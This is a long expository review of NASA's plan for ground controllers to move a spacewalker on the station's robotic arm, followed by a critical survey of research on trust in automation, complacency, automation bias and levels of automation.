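At 80 per cent of the usual speed, this comes to 16.75 minutes, which breaks the rule. To stay within fifteen minutes, the rider would have to keep within 80 per cent of the usual distance from the structure. The 80 per cent speed is only an illustration, because Lucier and colleagues do not give the reduced speed. The real delay could be longer, since the eight minutes for getting off include small adjustments, which also take longer from the ground.

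It is better if the rescue depends less on the arm, so planners try to choose positions from which the rider can get off with little or no arm movement, which they call self-return. A rider who can step straight onto the station does not need a fast arm or a working radio link. Self-return is presumably impossible at some worksites because they are too far from anything to hold on to.

The team can predict most breaks in the link, so it does not begin a sequence that could strand someone unless the forecast shows enough coverage to finish it. If contact fails unexpectedly for more than fifteen minutes, the spacewalkers go back to the airlock. A rider who needed the arm to get back would then also have to wait for M-Rescue. If that took another fifteen minutes, the rider would be on the arm for half an hour after contact was lost. Lucier and colleagues accept that the ground team cannot meet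 the fifteen-minute rule if it loses the ability to command the arm.

### What the simulations found

The developers first talked through a complete spacewalk with astronauts and instructors. In March and April 2023 they ran three sessions on NASA's station simulator, which reproduces the signal delay and the camera views, to compare team sizes and divisions of work. In July they added a full flight control team and a stand-in crew, and simulated rescues and long losses of contact.

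The team commanded the arm about as accurately as crews aboard the station, but the operators' mental load was heavy and slowed them down.

Signal delay was one reason, and the operator's workload was another. In orbit, M1 sits next to M2 and hears from the ground through one person, who keeps the messages short. A robotics controller in Houston follows several voice channels, reports to the flight director, talks to engineers, monitors the condition of the arm and other station systems, and revises the plan when the day runs late. Moving the job to Earth gave the operator more information but also more distractions.

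The developers responded with the M1 Tool and a team of five, where ordinary ground control of the arm uses three:

- *Ground M1* talks to the rider, follows the procedure and directs the operator.
- *Ground M1 Operator* sits with Ground M1 and sends the commands.
- *ROBO*, the robotics officer, checks commands and camera views, and coordinates the response to failures.
- *Systems* runs some of the cameras, monitors the equipment and investigates faults.
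- *Task* runs the other cameras, keeps track of time and replans the arm's movements.

The work of a single M2 in orbit therefore takes up part of three people's time on the ground. The team's designers recognised that a bigger team can also create confusion about who is doing what, so during small adjustments Ground M1 speaks directly to the rider, and the officer who normally relays instructions to the spacewalkers stays silent.

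Lucier and colleagues report that by September 2023 the new tool had eliminated errors in commanding motion, and the load had fallen. This is encouraging, but the developers were testing their own design, and they changed the tool and the roles in the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the lower load. A short run without errors is also consistent with a fairly high error rate. If 3 per cent of commands were wrong, a team would still issue 100 without a mistake about one time in twenty.

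### Earning trust one limit at a time

The station's arm was not designed for control from Earth. Braithwaite (2021) recalls in *Canadarm2* that the original plan had astronauts operating it at every step, as they had on the shuttle. But Currie and Rochlis warned in *Command and Telemetry Latency Effects on Operator Performance* that some robotic maintenance could take more time than crews had available.

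Ground controllers moved the arm for the first time on 24 February 2005, according to Rembala and Aziz (2005), in *Increasing the Utilization of the ISS Mobile Servicing System Through Ground Control*. NASA hedged the new capability with limits:

- The arm could not carry anything, including a person.
- In automatic joint modes, only one joint could move at a time.
- An automatic movement could cover at most five feet, or about 1.5 metres.
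- Controllers had to survey the whole working area within the previous 24 hours and check the station's configuration on every orbit.
- They needed continuous data from the arm throughout, and continuous video as well whenever it was within five feet of the station's structure.

*Remote Access* (Carey, 2005) describes the first test, in which ground controllers moved the free end of the station's robotic arm in five-foot steps for four and a half hours over two days. One controller wrote the commands and two others checked them. A few months later (in June 2005, according to *Space Station Robotic Arm Tests Completed*), the ground team made the arm latch on to a fixture on the station and let go, while the astronaut John Phillips monitored from inside. Ground controllers first used the arm outside a test for a camera survey of the station's exterior. They were still moving it in five-foot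 steps, according to Malik's *ISS Flexes Robotic Arm Remotely*.

NASA then dropped the limit on distance and the rule about moving one joint at a time. Controllers learned to walk the arm from one base to another, which meant working close to the structure. In 2008 a more complicated two-armed robot, Dextre, reached the station, and NASA soon decided to run it entirely from the ground. By 2021, Braithwaite writes, controllers on Earth were operating the station's Canadian robots the vast majority of the time. In one busy year they had sent more than 100,000 commands over 170 days, or nearly 600 a day.

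Controllers were slow to gain permission to move the arm without continuous data. Even in the first test, they sent a whole sequence of commands at once so that the arm would carry on if contact failed, but the rules still required continuous data. By 2020, after years of safety meetings, they could start a movement, lose the signal and know that built-in checks would make the arm finish in a safe state (NASASpaceflight, 2020).

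That permission does not apply when an astronaut is riding the arm. An empty arm can stay stopped for hours, but an astronaut on the end of it has limited oxygen and may be unable to reach the station. The controllers' long record of moving equipment is good evidence that they can send correct commands and handle a broken communications link. It is weaker evidence that they can respond to improvised requests from someone who may be tired, in a hurry or in trouble.

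Most of the trust in a ride on the arm is between people, with automation in the middle. The rider relies on the software that turns a destination into joint angles, but also on M1 to command the right movement, on M2 to notice a slip, and on the controllers who checked the path. Lucier and colleagues credit the success of having M2 on the ground largely to trust built over decades of training and working together.

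They say much the same about Ground M1. NASA's Crew Office, which represents the astronauts, had watched the controllers extend their work cautiously since 2005 and was inclined to accept their judgement. But astronauts also took part in the development from the start, and were particularly concerned about small adjustments without hand controllers. Several were satisfied only after the controllers demonstrated their tools to them.

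This account comes from the people who were trusted, and it doesn't measure what the astronauts believed. It shows that the Crew Office accepted the plan, but not that the office's confidence matched the risk. Unlike most people who depend on someone else's machine, many astronauts have learned to operate it, so they can better judge whether a movement looks right. NASA's *Astronauts Sophie Adenot and Jessica Meir study Canadarm2 robotic arm procedures* (2026) shows the two preparing on 17 August for a spacewalk to replace an antenna. Eight days later, Adenot was outside doing the work with Menon, who was attached to the arm.

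### The flight that has not happened

NASA's station managers approved Ground M1 for emergencies fairly easily, but they disagreed about whether demonstrating it during a routine spacewalk was worth the risk. Both responses make some sense, because the alternative may be worse in an emergency, while in a demonstration a person takes an extra risk so that others can learn. Without a demonstration, however, the first ride under Ground M1 will happen during an emergency.

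The compromise was to try Ground M1 during a camera repair in November 2023, with a fully trained M1 aboard and ready to take over. A few weeks beforehand, NASA postponed the repair in favour of more urgent work. The team ran two more simulations in 2024 to keep up its skills. By March 2025 the team had paused the project without flying the demonstration, although it considered Ground M1 ready to use if needed.

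NASA does not appear to have flown it since. NDTV's *NASA Astronaut Anil Menon Completes Nearly 7-Hour Spacewalk* reports that Delaney and Watkins operated the arm from inside the station again on 5 November 2026. Larger crews have made the shortage that prompted the project less likely, and CBS News says NASA plans to retire the station by the end of 2030, so there may not be many more chances to fly it.

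NASA does not keep a team permanently trained for Ground M1 either. If it needed one, it would assign experienced controllers, run new simulations and train an M-Rescue operator shortly before the spacewalk. That is sensible for a plan NASA may never use, but NASA would need a week or two of warning to be ready.

### A rescue at the press of a button

The Ground M1 team also considered automating the rescue. A crew member would send a single command, and the system would work out where the arm was, choose a series of movements and carry the rider to the airlock. The team dropped the idea because of cost, complexity and safety concerns.

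Letting software choose the arm's path is appealing because M-Rescue is a beginner doing a difficult job in an emergency. But a beginner would also struggle to judge whether the path was safe, and would have to either let the software run or stop it with the rider still stranded. The written rescue plans already cover every position the planners expect, so software would help most when the arm was somewhere unexpected or one of its joints had failed. Those situations are also the hardest to test in advance.

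Lucier and colleagues think the idea may return on the Moon or Mars, where an autonomous vehicle might carry an incapacitated astronaut to safety. An unconscious passenger cannot ask for a movement, confirm it or call for a stop, so someone else, or the vehicle itself, would have to do what a rider on the station's arm now does by looking around and speaking up.

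## How trust in automation forms, changes and is measured

An operator can rarely inspect everything a machine does, so she relies partly on trust. Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record so far. *Process* is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the current job.

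A crewmate might trust a lunar rover because it has avoided every rock for a month (performance), because she knows it measures distance with a laser and so can work in shadow (process), or because its makers designed it to drive near people (purpose). These reasons can conflict. If the rover enters dust that scatters the laser, its record is a reason to let it continue, but her knowledge of the laser is a reason to stop it. Trust based only on a record is least dependable in new conditions, because the record doesn't cover them.

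Lee and See say that trust can come from reasoning, from feeling, or from analogy, as when someone relies on a machine's reputation.

### Trust in which function, and when

Besides calibration, Lee and See want trust to have good *resolution*, meaning that it changes appreciably when the machine's capability does. It should also be *specific* to each function of the machine and to the current moment.

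*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why one overall level of trust is not enough. In it, 130 people searched drone photographs for threats with the help of an automatic detector, which reported either "Danger" or "Clear" at each of 100 sites. The least reliable version of the detector was right at 62 sites. It gave 36 false alarms and only 8 correct ones, so "Danger" was right 18 per cent of the time, while "Clear" was right 54 times out of 56, or 96 per cent. Someone who believed each message 62 per cent of the time would believe "Danger" far too often and "Clear" far too rarely.

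### What people bring with them

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed the research and divided trust by where it comes from. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. *Situational* trust depends on factors such as workload, mood and expertise in the task. *Learned* trust comes from experience with the system.

In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski report a study at NASA's Ames Research Center. Astronauts now follow a timetable that flight controllers write, but crews far from Earth may have to plan their own days. The researchers trained 31 people to use Playbook, scheduling software that marks an activity in red if it breaks a constraint. Some participants fitted 24 activities into a nearly empty day, and others rearranged a day that was already mostly full. Each person did this nine times.

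Average trust was 5.94 out of 7 and almost the same for both tasks. Trust was not significantly correlated with general disposition, confidence with technology, workload or scheduling experience. It was correlated with usability, at 0.69 for how attractive people found the software, 0.64 for efficiency and 0.41 for clarity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The missing correlations are weak evidence because a study of 31 people would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. The link with usability is stronger, but participants rated trust and usability at the end of the same session, and someone who liked Playbook could have given it higher ratings on everything. Playbook also worked consistently throughout, so the study doesn't show whether people would have trusted a pleasant program that made mistakes, which is the case that matters for safety.

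Experience can also lower trust in a specific technology without changing a person's general inclination to trust automation. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, surveyed 38 operators of uncrewed aircraft. Those with at least 100 hours of flying in crewed aircraft rated uncrewed aircraft systems as significantly less trustworthy than those with fewer hours did, but were no less inclined to trust automation in general.

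The experienced pilots may have known of dangers that the others had missed, or they may have been judging a small drone by airliner standards. An online survey of opinions can't show which group was better calibrated, because it doesn't measure how well the aircraft performed.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether someone uses a machine depends partly on what they think of the alternative, which is often doing the task themselves. Lee and Moray (1992) studied this in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual. The researchers made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault.

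Their later work compared trust with the operators' confidence in their own manual control. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) summarise it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves and worked by hand otherwise. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 60 out of 100. One rates her own skill at 40 and leaves the controller on, while the other rates his at 80 and switches it off. Training in manual control could therefore reduce reliance even if trust in the machine stayed the same. Someone with little training, such as the stand-in who would bring a rider back on the station's robot arm, may rely on software she only partly trusts.

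How much trust a person needs to leave automation in control depends on the situation as well as on their self-confidence. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-seat aeroplane that can taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a pilot aboard or on the ground. Three engineers and two pilots reviewed videos and flight data from about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. They estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment and how much trust the situation had called for. In this account, a person takes over when their trust falls below the level the situation calls for.

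The threshold was low during taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest on landing. During take-off the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, though the autopilot was no worse than before. Pilots sometimes took over while taxiing, where they saw little danger, because the autopilot accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. In some tests the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots tolerated larger motions when flying the aircraft themselves, even though they knew the autopilot had finer control.

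The threshold is a useful idea, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The five people inferred it later, partly from takeovers and body language, so the curves aren't independent evidence of why the takeovers happened. Five of the paper's seven authors also work for Ribbit, the company developing the technology.

### A model that counts successes and failures

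Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, set out to predict how trust changes from one task to the next. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a spread of probabilities over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two counts fix its shape, one for successes and one for failures. The predicted level of trust is the success count's share of the total:

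trust = success count / (success count + failure count)

Each success adds a fixed weight to the success count, and each failure adds a different weight to the failure count. The starting counts represent the person's attitude before seeing the machine work. Suppose both counts start at 2, each success adds 1, and each failure adds 3.

| Event | Success count | Failure count | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
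| Before any experience | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 18 successes | 20 | 2 | 0.91 |
| After one failure | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| After 30 more successes | 50 | 5 | 0.91 |

The failure multiplies the failure count by 2.5, so the success count has to grow by the same factor before trust recovers, which takes 30 successes. If the machine had failed on its first task, trust would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.29, and three successes would have restored it. In this model, high trust takes longer to restore than moderate trust.

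Long experience also makes trust harder to change. With counts of 200 and 20, trust is again 0.91, but one failure lowers it only to 0.90. If the machine broke completely, it would take 60 failures in a row to lower trust to 0.50, compared with six for the person whose counts were 20 and 2. Adjusting this slowly is sensible if the machine's ability never changes, as Guo and Yang assume, but it would be a serious mistake with a navigation system that had worked for years and then lost its signal.

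Over many tasks, trust in the model settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and the weights given to successes and failures. If the machine succeeds 90 per cent of the time, trust settles at 0.90 when the weights are equal, but at 0.75 when failures count three times as much. An operator has good reason to weigh failures heavily if one of them could kill somebody, even though the lower figure may look like distrust.

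### Which parts of the model have support

Experiments agree most that trust rises when automation succeeds and falls when it fails. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports this pattern for a table-clearing robot, and Yang and colleagues found it in a memory task with 75 people. In each of 40 trials, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen earlier, received advice from an imperfect automated aid, made a final choice and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the participant's own answers, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

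In the model, a failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even when both have the same weight. If both weights are 1 and the starting counts are 20 for successes and 2 for failures, a success adds 0.4 points on a 100-point scale and a failure removes 4.0, because someone who has seen mostly successes learns more from a failure. A larger drop after a failure therefore does not show that people judge failures too harshly. Better evidence for unequal weights comes from Guo and Yang, who fitted the model to the ratings of 39 people working with simulated drones and found that failures generally had the larger weight.

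Guo and Yang then predicted each person's ratings using data from the other 38 participants, the person's own first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, although they had removed some of the behavioural information those models can use. Most people's trust settled as the trials went on, but the experiment lasted only about an hour.

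The model does not account for the outcome of a decision. In the picture task, participants who first chose correctly and then received bad advice lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it and got the final answer wrong, but 3.7 if they ignored it and were right, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. This is worrying for hazardous work, because a rover that misses an astronaut by luck has shown the same fault as one that hits her.

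It also fits some people badly. Guo and Yang called those who followed it "Bayesian decision makers", after the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Others were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Chung and Yang found the same three types with their less reliable detector, and could predict a person's type from seven personal characteristics with 70 per cent accuracy. That accuracy might not help in choosing or training operators, because guessing the most common type every time would do as well if seven in ten people were of that type.

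### Questionnaires, behaviour and the body

Most trust scores come from questionnaires. A common one, by Jian and colleagues, has 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements and average the answers. One statement is about familiarity, which isn't the same as trust, since knowing a machine well can make people trust it less.

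Yang and colleagues gave participants this questionnaire and another by Muir and Moray at the end of their picture task. Participants had also given a single rating after each trial, so the researchers could compare both questionnaires with the last of those ratings. All three scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Aid's reliability | Last single rating | Jian and colleagues' questionnaire | Muir and Moray's questionnaire |
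|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures rank the aids correctly, but people with the 80 per cent aid appear fairly well calibrated on the single rating and deeply distrustful on the questionnaires. A trust score is not a probability, so 80 is not necessarily the right score for a machine that works 80 per cent of the time. Researchers can use these scales to see whether trust moves in the right direction, but not to tell whether it is too high.

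The choice of questionnaire can also change which groups of users appear to differ. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), Muir and Moray's questionnaire separated all three types of user, but Lyons and Guznov's showed no significant difference between the oscillators and the disbelievers.

Observing what people do avoids the wording problem. Chung and Yang recorded whether participants accepted the detector's message blindly or opened the photographs to check it. The disbelievers were the least likely to follow it blindly, so the ratings were somewhat related to behaviour. But checking took participants away from a steering task that also earned points. If leaving that task lost them more points, more of them would probably accept the message unchecked without trusting the detector any more.

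A study of British rail signallers shows that people can rely on automation at work without strongly trusting it. The signallers supervised software that sets the routes for trains, and they could override it or turn it off. Researchers observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes across four control centres, and noted what each was doing every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. When asked whether they trusted the system, they gave answers that were neutral overall, yet in only one session did a signaller choose not to use it. They thought it worked well on normal days and badly during disruption, and they stepped in where they expected trouble.

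Signallers who intervened less reported more trust in the software and a better understanding of it. Time spent monitoring had no clear relation to any of their answers. The researchers compared 19 signallers' responses to 19 statements with how much they monitored, intervened and did other things. About three of these 57 tests would look significant by chance. Nine did, so some of the relationships are probably real, but any one of the nine could be due to chance.

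Understanding distinguished the groups more often than reliability did, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability matters most. One possible reason is that every signaller used much the same software, so reliability may have varied too little to explain much of the difference between the groups.

Researchers have also tried to infer trust from brain activity, sweating and eye movements. This appeals to designers because an operator has no time for a questionnaire during an emergency. Guo and Yang object that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. Even a clean signal would be hard to interpret on a spacewalk, where an astronaut may sweat from exertion. Researchers must also first train the software to recognise which signals go with trust, usually by comparing them with ratings or behaviour, so its estimates have the weaknesses of whichever measure they use.

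A person with a high trust score may therefore still not rely on the machine. She may trust her own skill more, or find checking so easy that she does it anyway. When the danger is high, she may need more trust than usual before she relies on the machine. A rule may also require her to work by hand. Researchers studying reliance have to record it, preferably both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

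### What astronauts say they would accept

Researchers can measure trust in systems that do not yet exist only by asking people about them. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 123 people in NASA's offices for astronauts and analogue astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people began the survey and 25 finished it. Of the 27, eight had flown in space and 17 had analogue experience.

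None of the 27 respondents favoured an AI that made decisions entirely by itself. Sixteen liked the idea of deciding together with it, and 14 wanted a human to decide with AI as a tool (some evidently chose both). The survey then described four situations, from routine checks to a hole in the hull. Respondents most often wanted the AI to carry out commands under supervision, and nearly all wanted a human to be able to override it at any time. They wanted the AI to be more reliable as the danger increased, and in one situation 92 per cent wanted it to be at least 99 per cent free of errors.

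Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for the possibility that people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. The answers are also hard to turn into requirements. An AI that made 100 decisions a day and got 99 per cent of them right would still average one mistake a day, which might be acceptable for planning experiments but fatal for life support. And since the respondents were imagining an AI, their answers show designers what astronauts would want, but not how they would treat a real one after six uneventful months.

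### Is trust the right thing to aim for?

Some of this research gives designers reason to be wary of treating trust as a goal. Marquez and colleagues suggest that making software easier to use may be a new way to improve trust in it. Guo and Yang imagine a household robot that detects a drop in its owner's trust and acts to win it back. Chung and Yang list apologies, promises and denials among the methods others have tried for restoring trust after a failure. None of these fixes the fault. If the owner's trust dropped because the robot had become unreliable, the drop was useful, and a robot that reversed it would make her less safe.

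The usual reply is that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which will sometimes mean lower trust. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, says that calibrated trust shows when people neither misuse nor disuse the automation. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice a team that measures only average trust and treats any increase as success is not aiming for calibration, even if it claims to be.

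A better test would compare trust when the system is working well with trust when it is not. Suppose a new display raises people's trust ratings from 60 to 75 in good conditions and from 40 to 55 in bad ones. People trust the system more, but they distinguish good conditions from bad no better than before. A display that produced ratings of 75 and 30 would have helped them do so. Making software easier to use might have either effect, because clear labels can help an operator spot a bad plan, but a polished screen can make a bad plan look finished.

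Calibration is not enough by itself, though, because people can be perfectly calibrated about a machine that fails half the time. Calibration also requires someone to know how well the system performs, which is difficult when serious failures are rare. No astronaut could give a calibrated rating of NASA's plan to have a team on Earth move a spacewalker on the robot arm, because the team has never done it with a real person. She could still learn which failures the team had and had not practised in simulation.

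## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

Someone who checks a machine that works 999 times out of 1,000 will almost always find nothing wrong, so she tends to check it less over time. People often call this over-reliance, a term that covers several problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The table separates four of them, using the example of a crewmate supervising a rover driving near an astronaut on the Moon.

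| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | She checks the automation too seldom | She looks at the rover's camera view every ten minutes instead of every minute |
| Automation bias | She accepts a wrong recommendation, or misses a problem that the machine did not flag | She approves a path to the left although the camera shows the astronaut there |
| Loss of situation awareness | She no longer knows what is happening or what will happen next | The rover hands her the controls and she does not know where the astronaut is |
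| Loss of skill | She can no longer do the task well by hand | She sees the astronaut but brakes badly, because she has not driven for months |

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from failed automation the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Lost awareness and lost skill can both cause it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The four problems make one another worse. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how this happens in mostly automated industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but then depend on a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

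Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

An operator who has stopped watching also loses track of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to do this.

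The operator's skill will have faded too, because physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and leaves it swinging around the target. When the plant responds oddly, an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or her own clumsy control.

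An operator is poorly equipped to judge a computer's advice, because the computer may weigh more factors than she can, and faster. She can only ask whether its decision looks acceptable. The less she knows about the current state of the plant, the more decisions will look acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose one of the rover's wheels starts to drag and the software steers slightly the other way. The rover holds its course, and the crewmate sees nothing unusual until the software can no longer compensate. She then has to take over a rover in much worse condition than she expected.

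More reliable automation fails less often, but it also gives operators less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument relies on other people's studies and concerns the plants of the early 1980s, where former manual operators supervised the automation. She worried that their successors would not have the same skills.

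### Twenty minutes of steady performance

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people watch automation less closely when it usually works. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

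After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant-reliability group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so the result applies to steady automation whether or not it is good. Perhaps the changes in reliability gave the other participants a reason to keep looking.

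But when participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This need not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because a short session in which people know they are looking for faults is much easier than a night shift at a quiet plant. The experiment does show that complacency can arise from competition for attention as well as from boredom.

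The evidence on attention is less consistent outside the laboratory. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings about partly automated cars as mixed. For example, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not.

### Following a machine that is wrong

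Complacency concerns where people look, while automation bias also concerns what they do with the information in front of them. Researchers divide automation bias into *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were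 always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The students with the aid still had the higher total score, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits.

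| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. Skitka seems to have given the unaided students full marks for those events because they had no aid to mislead them. The scoring therefore probably understates how much the aid helped.

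Even on that scoring, the aid added 11.2 points on the events it handled correctly and took away 6.2 on the others, so it was worth having if all mistakes were equally serious. The students would have done better without it if the events where it failed mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the rest. That could easily be true in hazardous work, because the situations designers did not foresee may also be the most dangerous.

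The aid was right about 94 per cent of the time, but the students estimated about 81 per cent, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. They found the task as difficult as the other group did and steered no better, so they do not appear to have put the effort they saved into steering.

Commission errors can happen in at least three ways. A person may never look at the other instruments, may look but dismiss what they show, or may look without taking in the readings. More frequent checking would help only in the first case.

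A wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer. In one simulated process-control task, participants worked for several trials with a perfect decision aid, which then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but accuracy fell much further when the aid was wrong than when it disappeared and people knew they had to think for themselves.

A second person may not catch the error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated the comparison with two-person crews, who were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. This is discouraging for any system that relies on crewmates to check each other. The station's robot-arm crews work this way, although they have trained for it.

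Robinette and colleagues (2016) found that people would follow a robot even after seeing it make mistakes. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, taking a roundabout route for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a small follow-up test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not go back to the entrance.

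A long record of success cannot explain this, because half the participants had just watched the robot perform badly. Participants may have thought a robot built for emergencies had information about the fire that they lacked. They had no quick way to check, and some may have assumed the researchers would keep them safe. The experiment shows that people under pressure may follow a machine's directions, but not how much the participants trusted it.

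In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the machine's mistakes. Modern AI produces advice differently, but people may respond to it in much the same way. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate, although the least experienced were more likely to follow it.

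### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when automation stops and a person has to carry on alone. Students made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that follows written rules. Depending on the condition, a student made every decision, shared the work with the program, or left all of it to the program.

In Endsley and Kiris's study, people who had left the decisions to an expert system took longer to decide when it failed. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people who had not relied on it, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to watching the system solve it. If they were right, showing a supervisor more data will not by itself keep her ready to take over.

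Being at the controls may also help people notice a failure, but flight simulation experiments from the 1970s had mixed results. In some, people watching an autopilot detected failures better than people who were steering, while in others they were slower.

These experiments provide little evidence about the loss of skill. A student who learned a task that morning has little skill to lose, and a session of an hour or two is too short for that skill to fade. Researchers would have to follow trained operators for months to measure the effect.

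### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose touch with work they hand over, more automation should help them while it works and hurt them more when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this by combining the results of 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more at any of the four stages of a task, from gathering information to acting, or if it took over later stages.

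Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. In each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and also ranked the results. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
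|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The general pattern fits the prediction, although the workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These figures measure how consistently more automation went with a better or worse result, not how large the difference was.

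The researchers also looked at six experiments in which the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only analysed information. The figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments, much worse than the overall −0.34. They concluded that designers who worry about breakdowns should keep people involved in choosing actions. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments supplied any data on breakdowns and members of the same research team had carried out both.

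One of the 18 experiments is especially relevant to spacewalks. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness, and all three relationships were perfectly consistent in the meta-analysis. NASA has used the general trade-off in its teaching slides as part of an argument for making automation easier to understand.

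Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that the trade-off applies to complex work. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning considered the other four alongside early results from their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of procedure automation. With more automation, the operators' situation awareness improved, but their performance and workload showed no consistent change.

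The other four experiments also gave little support to the trade-off. Routine performance was better with more automation in one, worse in another, and not consistently different in the remaining two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found that it fell.

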